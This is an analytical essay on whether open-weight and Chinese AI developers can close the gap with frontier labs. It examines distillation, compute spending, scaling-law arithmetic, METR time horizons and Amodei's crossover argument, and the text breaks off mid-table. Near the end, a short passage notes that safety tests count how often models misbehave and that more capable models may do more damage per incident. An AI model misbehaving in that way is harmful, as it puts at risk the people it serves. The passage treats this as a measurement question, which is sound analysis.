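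DeepSeek's attention design and reinforcement learning method show that a follower can invent important techniques. Scarce compute may even help, since a risky experiment costs less when the training run is small. But testing new ideas takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. They can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch therefore thinks that innovation, if anything, favours the leaders.

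Followers can copy a method quickly, and several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used roughly half the compute. But a follower that learns a method on the day of a release still needs months to train its own model. Leaders can also copy followers, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing their work.

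If copying spared followers most of their experiments, final training runs should take up most of their research compute. Denain and Wu tested this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
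| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Both Chinese companies spent more than three quarters of the money on other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. MiniMax's higher share for released models fits the idea that followers can skip some exploration, but much of that share comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%.

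Total spending supports the copying explanation more than the shares do. By these estimates, OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs, compared with about $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was working on more products and problems. Still, both companies remained competitive with a small fraction of OpenAI's exploratory spending, which would be hard to explain if they had learned nothing from the leaders.

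### What distillation adds

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible token. People now also use the word for training on the teacher's written answers, which requires only customer access to the teacher.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller open-weight models by training them on written answers. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, about 4 billion tokens, without using reinforcement learning.

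| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics, but it did much worse in science. The loss from using a smaller model depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only about two thirds as high on the other two tests.

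DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher model. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. For a developer with a small model and little compute, distilling from a strong teacher model was the better choice.

These results are hard to convert into compute savings. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score by several times, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. The savings are probably smaller across many abilities at once. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation saved at most sixfold, and that figure measures tokens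 rather than compute. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but does not remove it.

### Anthropic's accusations

By March 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than to either of the others. Epoch uses a rounder figure of 10 million exchanges and guesses 10,000 tokens for each, which gives a total of 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The count of exchanges comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

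DeepSeek has commented on its use of OpenAI's models, but not of Claude. It states in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic text. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This statement covers pretraining, whereas the kind of distillation Anthropic alleges would mostly happen in post-training.

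Independent evidence that developers trained on rivals' output is weak. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but a model could pick that up from AI-written text on the web. Comparisons of the words that models use unusually often suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Google's. Similar hints have led some people to suspect that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

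The accused companies have kept up since then. Moonshot's K3, announced in July, came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. That could mean distillation continued, or that it never mattered much to Moonshot's progress.

### Why distillation does not overtake the leader

A student model learns to produce what its teacher produces, so it has no correct solutions to copy for problems the teacher cannot solve. But a developer who can check answers can sample the teacher many times and keep only its correct solutions, and a student trained on those could in principle beat the teacher's average. R1, for example, solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but 90% at least once in 64 attempts.

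None of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched it. One of them, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 70.0% on AIME and 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, below R1 on both, even though it uses nearly twice as many parameters per token. DeepSeek concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take compute.

Distillation also takes time. The follower has to wait until it can use the leader's model, then collect answers and train on them, while the leader works on its next model. The leader can lengthen the wait by keeping its best model in-house or selling it only to selected customers.

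## Why does a flattening curve shrink the gap?

Suppose one developer always has ten times as much compute as another. Under an ordinary scaling law, the difference in loss between their models still shrinks as both models grow. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use the same law to argue for a stronger conclusion, that a developer whose spending more than triples every year will eventually have little advantage over one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. They call models built or run on small budgets "meek."

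### A fixed tenfold advantage

The three MIT researchers used a version of the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss and C is the number of training operations, assuming the developer strikes the best balance between a larger model and more text. The 1.7 is the floor, which is above zero because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The rest of the formula gives the removable loss. The exponent, 0.155, determines how fast the removable loss falls as compute grows, and 1070 is a constant that fits the formula to measured losses. The floor depends on the text, so these losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's losses below 1, which are for code.

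Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the removable loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70.

| Follower's operations | Follower's removable loss | Leader's, with ten times the compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

The middle row roughly matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's position against a leader using 10²⁶ operations. Each time both developers multiply their compute by ten, the gap shrinks by 30%, because both move to a flatter part of the curve.

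The paper also offers a way to judge how large such gaps are. An ideal observer reads human text and sees the probability each model gave to every token. To identify the better model with a 5% risk of error, the observer needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 43 tokens for a gap of 0.061 and 62 for a gap of 0.043. The smaller gap makes the models harder to tell apart, but a short paragraph is still enough.

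### When the leader's spending grows too

Gundlach and his co-authors then let the two budgets diverge, using three yearly growth factors. Chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. Better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, which is the historical fivefold yearly growth in training compute divided by 1.4.

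The follower benefits from chips and algorithms but not from extra spending, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 times a year. The leader's grows 14 times. If both start with effective compute C₀, the gap after t years is:

gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

In the paper's example both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations.

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
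|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

Each year the leader removes 34% of its removable loss and the follower removes 19%. They start with equal amounts, so the leader pulls ahead at first. But 34% of a small number can be less than 19% of a larger one. Once the leader's removable loss is down to about half of the follower's, both improve by the same amount. After that, the follower improves by more each year and the gap shrinks, even though the leader's budget is still growing.

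Setting the rate of change of the gap to zero gives the date of the peak:

peak = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so it doesn't affect when the gap peaks, though it does affect how large the gap is. Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article for MIT's business school, puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the result of the paper's formula with these values.

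The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.057, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the formula puts the peak at nine years, which the paper rounds to about ten. More recent fits give exponents around 0.1, which would put it at about five years. The leader's later spending matters less. In the paper's simulations, slowing or stopping that spending's growth after five years barely changed the gap, because the leader had little removable loss left by then.

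The argument so far is about loss, which is hard to translate into usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap also closes eventually on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, but can persist or widen on measures without one.

### Why the lag can grow while the quality gap shrinks

The paper does not calculate how many months behind the follower is. The formula and figures here are an addition to its model.

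Let R be the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's on the same date, and let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The leader was at the follower's current level when its own effective compute was R times smaller, so:

lag in years = ln R / ln G

For R = 10 and G = 14, the lag is about 10 months. Neither the exponent nor the floor appears in the formula, so a flatter curve doesn't shorten the lag, though it does reduce the difference in loss that a tenfold lead produces. In the example with a fixed tenfold advantage, the quality gap fell from 0.061 to 0.043 while the lag stayed the same.

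For the developer with $1,000, the quality gap eventually shrinks while the lag keeps growing. Each year R grows 3.57-fold, which adds almost six months to the lag. After ten years, the quality gap is less than half its peak, but the developer is nearly five years behind.

Slower progress at the frontier also lengthens the lag. If leaders stopped increasing their spending, G would fall from 14 to 3.9. A follower that still had a tenth of their effective compute would end up about 20 months behind, because the leaders would have taken longer to achieve that tenfold increase. A spending slowdown shortens the lag only if followers use it to close the compute gap.

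The formula also gives the leader's advantage in effective compute for a given lag. At G = 14, a four-month lag implies that the leader has only 2.4 times as much as the follower. The evidence for open-weight models in early 2026 best fits a lag of six to eight months, which implies a factor of 4 to 6. If those followers had a tenth of the leaders' compute, they must have been getting about twice as much out of each operation.

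That inference is fragile because it depends on G. The factors for chips and spending are fairly secure, as Epoch AI now estimates them at 1.49 and 3.5, close to the paper's values. The pace of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of about three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts post-training and better data, estimates ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

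With training compute growing fivefold a year, that interval puts G between 10 and 250. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then lag by 5 to 12 months, or 7 months at Epoch's best guess. Open-weight developers lagged by about 7 months, so at that rate they could have had a tenth of the compute and no special efficiency. At Epoch's best guess, the quality gap would also peak earlier, after about two years.

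Real followers raise their spending too, so the fixed ratio describes them better than the $1,000 budget does. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the gap in capabilities between American and Chinese developers has been fairly steady because the overall compute gap has not changed much. A constant R and G would produce a constant lag.

### Users with a fixed budget

Most people run models that someone else has trained. In a second calculation, *Meek Models* represents them with a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. Based on data on falling prices, it assumes that this budget buys a model nine times larger every year. Under the Chinchilla law, a model nine times larger should also be trained on nine times as much text, which takes 81 times the compute. Algorithmic progress adds another factor of 2.8. The effective compute behind the user's model therefore grows about 227-fold a year,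 compared with 14-fold for the leader's. The user quickly catches up with the leader and then stays level, since there is no better model to buy.

The researchers acknowledge that this calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice. But even without the extra factor of 2.8, the user catches up if prices fall more than 3.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

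A more serious problem is that the user's budget is set per token, and reasoning models write far more tokens for each answer. An answer can therefore cost more even as tokens get cheaper. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the best score available for a fixed cost levelled off, so users on a fixed budget fell behind. Budgets mattered much less in mathematics, where a model that cost $0.10 to test performed about as well as one from three months earlier that cost $1.00. They also mattered less in software engineering, though the data there were sparse.

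The evidence in *Meek Models* is also mixed. The paper uses MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to compare the best model overall with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1.00 per million tokens. The gap between their scores narrowed sharply, but it was widest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the training model allows.

A more direct test of the training model requires knowing how much compute each developer used, but the only data available were parameter counts for open models, a rough substitute. On that measure, the gap was constant or growing. This is consistent with the theory, under which the gap for 7-billion-parameter models would peak around 2027, but does not support it. The only clear convergence in the data was on a test with a maximum score, at a fixed price per token.

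### Do followers get the same algorithms?

The $1,000 calculation assumes that both developers have the same algorithms at the same time. Epoch calls the assumption of equal software quality "clearly false," although one of its well-known estimates relied on it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the effects of compute, release date and developer on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period. The spread between developers was larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from each operation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, one model could be about 40 times better than another at turning compute into performance.

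Such differences change R directly. At G = 14, a leader with ten times the compute and three times the efficiency is 15 months ahead. If the follower is three times as efficient instead, the lead shrinks to five or six months.

Mertens and colleagues still attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that developers that can't keep increasing their compute will probably fall behind. But their data end in March 2025. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that efficiency has become more important at the frontier.

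Followers might also improve their efficiency faster than leaders do. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looked at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures are uncertain because the results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and later developers may have trained their models for the benchmarks. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. If the compute needed to match an old model does fall that much faster than the frontier's algorithms improve, perhaps because followers can distil from the leaders, R shrinks even at constant relative spending, and the $1,000 model would understate followers' progress.

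### Is there a fixed target?

The scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and his co-authors argue that models converge because there is only so much to learn from that text, and the skills left for larger models to learn are increasingly rare. They are unsure whether their result still applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns. They also warn that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For instance, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

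This limitation has become more important since the paper came out. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable, so a developer can build a lead that does not show up on the curve. Extra inference compute is less of a problem if, as the paper assumes, it substitutes for training compute, because its returns then diminish in the same way.

### Gains that only large developers get

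The model also assumes that a new algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Members of the same MIT group tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, and small Transformers, the design that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

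Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, the researchers estimate that algorithms became about 3,400 times more efficient. Two changes that work better at larger scale account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress might have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips. Epoch notes that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out better data and post-training.

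*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too. A developer with a fixed budget would still improve slowly as chips got cheaper.

A twentyfold gain over a decade is about 1.35 times a year. If the $1,000 developer has that rate instead of 2.8, and everything else stays the same, the gap peaks at 4.6 years and its peak doubles to 0.41. After ten years the gap is 0.30 instead of 0.09. It still shrinks eventually, but the follower spends many more years well behind. DeepSeek and Moonshot train at scales far above those of the MIT experiments, so they should benefit much more from such algorithms. The objection most weakens the paper's prediction that very small developers will catch up.

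## On which measures does the gap close, and on which does it persist?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge in loss, which has a floor. Customers pay for finished work, and it is much less obvious that useful work has a similar limit. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the loss argument, worked out which measures of ability behave like loss and which do not.

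### One error rate, two gaps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The length of task it completes half the time is:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

Halving the error rate doubles this length. The table compares a leader with a follower that always makes twice as many errors.

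| Errors per step (follower, leader) | Success on ten-step tasks | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 90%, 95% | 69, 138 |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 99.0%, 99.5% | 693, 1,386 |

From the first row to the second, both developers cut their errors tenfold. The gap in success on ten-step tasks shrinks from about five percentage points to half a point, while the gap in task length grows from 69 steps to 693. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use these models. One checks the code at fixed intervals and wants it to be right as often as possible, so the choice of model soon stops mattering. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so the better model remains worth choosing.

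The formula comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who also tested how long models could keep up a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words, then asked it to look up word after word and keep a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All the open models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of these, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. If the models completed these lengths half the time and the formula held exactly, Claude's error rate would be 0.16% per step and GPT-5's 0.03%, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

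The formula doesn't hold exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes, although reasoning models largely avoided this. Models can also notice and correct errors, which the formula rules out.

### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues treat a measure as a function P(C) that rises smoothly, or at least never falls, as effective compute C grows. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, which is still greater than 1. Both start at C₀. The measure is *converging* if

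P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows

for every such a, b and C₀. On a *persisting* measure, the gap may level off or grow forever. The paper calls the two kinds "meek" and "mighty."

The gap closes on every measure with an upper limit. As the leader's compute grows, its score approaches the lowest value that no score can exceed. The follower's compute also grows without limit, so it eventually passes any level the leader once had, and the follower's score approaches the same value. The gap between the two scores therefore shrinks towards zero, however slowly the follower's effective compute grows.

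On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The theorem also requires the measure's growth to be fairly regular. After t years the logarithm of the leader's compute is t × ln b + ln C₀, and the follower's is t × ln a + ln C₀. Their ratio approaches ln b / ln a, and taking a second logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. With the growth factors used for the $1,000 developer, b = 14 and a = 3.9, the difference settles at about 0.66, so a measure that grows like log log C leaves a permanent gap.

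Very few measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when a developer squares its compute, for instance from 10²⁶ operations to 10⁵². In practice, then, whether the gap closes on a measure depends on whether that measure has a ceiling.

The theorem assumes that the two budgets grow at different rates. If a follower instead always has a tenth of the leader's compute, the gap stays constant on a measure proportional to log C, shrinks on measures that grow more slowly, and widens on those that grow faster. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that general capability indexes that, like Epoch's, combine many tests rise roughly in proportion to log C. Such a follower should therefore stay a steady number of points behind, which fits the gaps of 7 and 8 points that Epoch measured for open-weight models. A developer on a fixed budget would fall further behind every year on the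 same index.

### Benchmarks, nines and chess

Scores from 0 to 100% converge because they have a ceiling, but the same results can be restated as ratios of error rates, which have no ceiling. If an answer requires T correct tokens and the removable loss is L, the probability of getting the whole answer right is about e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is about LT. Halving the error rate then requires halving the removable loss, which takes roughly 90 times the effective compute under the Chinchilla law.

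Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines has no ceiling, and by this reasoning it rises in proportion to log C. Over a million tasks, a model with three nines fails 1,000 times and one with four fails 100 times, though their scores differ by only 0.09 percentage points. At the exponent used earlier, each additional nine requires about 2.8 million times the effective compute, which would take the leader 5.6 years and the $1,000 developer 10.9 years. The leader's advantage would therefore grow by less than a tenth of a nine a year.

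In chess, too, the gap between engines closes when they play humans but persists when they play each other. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Experiments with board games such as Hex and Connect Four found that ratings rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so rating gaps persist. Against a human champion rated 2,800, an engine rated 3,200 should score 91% and one rated 3,600 should score 99%. If both engines gain 800 points, they should score 99.9% and 99.99% against the champion, but the stronger should still score 91% against the weaker. Any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a better engine adds almost nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans.

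### METR's time horizons

The time horizon is the best-known measure without a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Fogelson and colleagues used METR's trend for a stylized comparison. Leader and follower start level at GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The follower keeps its spending constant, so it moves along the same path at only 55% of the speed. Running the paper's published constants gives these results:

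| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's 50% horizon | Follower's 50% horizon | Gap in success, 1-hour tasks | Gap in success, 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 points | 13 points |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 33 points | 43 points |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 19 points | 41 points |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 3 points | 8 points |

The gap in horizon grows indefinitely, while the gaps on fixed tasks open and then close. As long as both developers follow the same path, though, the follower's lag in time is the same on every measure. After ten years, the follower is where the leader was after five and a half, so it is four and a half years behind.

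Real models show part of this pattern. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. For Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, tested that November, a comment in the LessWrong discussion *how far behind are open models* gives METR's figures as 58 and 15 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is therefore 2.4 times as long at 50% success and 1.7 times as long at 80%. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through each model's two figures, implies that GPT-5 completes 95% of four-minute tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking completes 94%. The implied rates are 66% and 49% for one-hour tasks, and 39% and 19% for four-hour tasks.

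In METR's trend, the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. Under the loss law alone, the leader would need about 20 months to halve its error rate and so double its horizon. Something else, presumably reinforcement learning, must be driving most of the improvement. This weakens the comparison's assumption about how fast that improvement reaches followers.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the difference between Kimi's 15-minute horizon and GPT-5's 25-minute horizon may mean very little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that treating the human data differently changed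 doubling times by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons at high reliability are less certain still. Toby Ord had proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts, citing an analysis by Gus Hamilton, that the rate falls as the task proceeds. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Horizons can still be classed as a measure on which the gap persists, because Hamilton found that better models fail less at every point in a task while the shape of the curve hardly changes, so horizons at all success rates lengthen together.

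### How long a gap can widen first

As with loss, the gap on a converging measure widens before it closes. In the METR comparison, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks about five years after the start. The leader completes half of these tasks after 3.1 years and the follower after 5.7. For tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, the leader reaches the same rate after 6.3 years and the follower after 11.4. The follower lags by more years on harder tasks, even though the two success rates converge on each task.

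Benchmark results can miss the period when followers catch up, because researchers replace a benchmark once the leaders approach 100%, often before followers have caught up on it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all past models on one fixed set is a mistake. Because each new test starts with a new gap, a series of them may never show convergence, even if followers would eventually catch up on every test.

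A follower takes longer to catch up when leaders keep their methods secret. The comparison assumes that everyone's algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year. If the follower's algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year because less of that progress leaked out, and the leader's path stayed the same, the follower would reach the halfway point on four-hour tasks after 10.6 years instead of 5.7. If it got better chips but no new algorithms, it would take about 25 years. The theorem remains true in all these cases, but equality in 25 years is of little use to a company or government today.

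The paper proves that the same measures still converge if spending slows and both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer.

### When only rank pays

Some rewards depend on which developer is best, not on the size of its lead. If a government awards a contract each year to the developer of the highest-scoring model, the leader can win every time even as the scores converge, because it is still slightly ahead. The framework does not cover such contests, since the reward depends on several developers' abilities at once.

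How much a tiny lead helps depends on how precisely the contest measures it. Suppose the models succeed on 99.0% and 99.5% of ten-step tasks, and a buyer compares them by giving each 100 such tasks. The better model has fewer failures about 47% of the time, the two tie 35% of the time, and the worse one wins 18% of the time. With 10,000 tasks each, the better model almost always wins. A follower can therefore expect to win some noisy contests but almost no precise ones.

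### Choosing the measure

The mathematics can show whether the gap closes or persists on a given measure, but not whether that measure tracks value or harm. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units of equal worth. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but the difference between two scores may reflect a small improvement or a huge one. Lewis notes that for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less.

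Time horizons are closer to economic value than loss is, because people pay for labour by time. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the discrepancy was growing. So a widening gap in METR horizons may overstate how fast the gap in useful work is widening.

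Buyers can also make up for a weaker model by running it more than once. By the curves above, two independent attempts by Kimi K2 Thinking at a one-hour task would succeed at least once 74% of the time, compared with 66% for one attempt by GPT-5. An informal LessWrong calculation, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, found that two attempts by a Chinese model were usually enough to match one by the American leader. This assumes that failures are independent and that someone can recognise the successful attempt. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repetition helps only with that last group.

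A safety test that measures how often a model misbehaves can only score between 0 and 100%, so the gap between developers' results will close. But Fogelson and colleagues point out that a more capable model may do more damage each time it misbehaves. If the frequency of misbehaviour halves every year while the damage per incident triples, expected harm grows by 50% a year.

The compute gap, which the theory takes as given, also depends on what customers pay for. If they pay for something with a ceiling, a leader that outspends its rivals gains only a temporary advantage and has less reason to keep outspending them. The advantage lasts if customers pay for ever longer tasks or ever fewer failures, and it can then finance the next increase in spending.

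## Did flattening cause the catch-up, or did cheap early gains from a new method?

Diminishing returns could bring a follower close to the leaders, but they may not be why DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics in January 2025. Developers were just then shifting their efforts from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Several explanations fit that timing, but they differ in what should have happened next.

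If returns to pretraining had flattened, the quality gap should have stayed small and kept shrinking, because leaders could no longer regain their advantage by spending more. If reinforcement learning gave cheap gains only while it was new, the gap should have reopened once leaders spent more on it than followers could afford. Alternatively, followers may have had more resources than their training budgets suggested, including chips for research, copied methods and distilled data. The gap should then narrow when followers have more of these resources and widen when they have fewer.

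### Amodei's crossover point

A week after R1 came out, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the catch-up came from cheap early gains from a new method. He started from ordinary scaling, where each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar improvement. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods make each step cheaper, he guessed by about fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on better models.

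Companies occasionally find something new to scale. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Every company was still spending very little on it, so going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains," and any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would soon pass as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

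His dollar range was about right. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting V3. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain V3.

Amodei used the crossover point to explain R1 but not V3. He judged that V3 performed close to American models 7 to 10 months older and cost no less than the usual trend would predict. He also cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

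Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to expect the leaders to pull away. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply on the AI platform Hugging Face, argued instead that Chinese open models had caught up and might soon take the lead.

### How long reinforcement learning stayed cheap

OpenAI published a chart of o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against its reinforcement learning compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads it as a rise from about 33% to 66% for a hundredfold increase in compute, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 16-point gain costs an extra $0.9 million when spending rises from $0.1 million to $1 million, and an extra $900 million when it rises from $100 million to $1 billion.

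On such a curve, the gap between two developers with equally good methods and base models depends only on the ratio of their reinforcement learning compute. While a run costs $1 million, most serious developers can match the leader's spending, so there is hardly any gap. When a run costs hundreds of millions, that ratio moves towards the ratio of the companies' total compute. Put this way, Amodei's argument predicts that the gap will reopen once and then stop growing, at about 16 points if the leader has ten times the compute.

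Early gains from reinforcement learning require little extra compute, but this phase ends when reinforcement learning becomes a large part of total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction s of the pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10s) / (1 + s).

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
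|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
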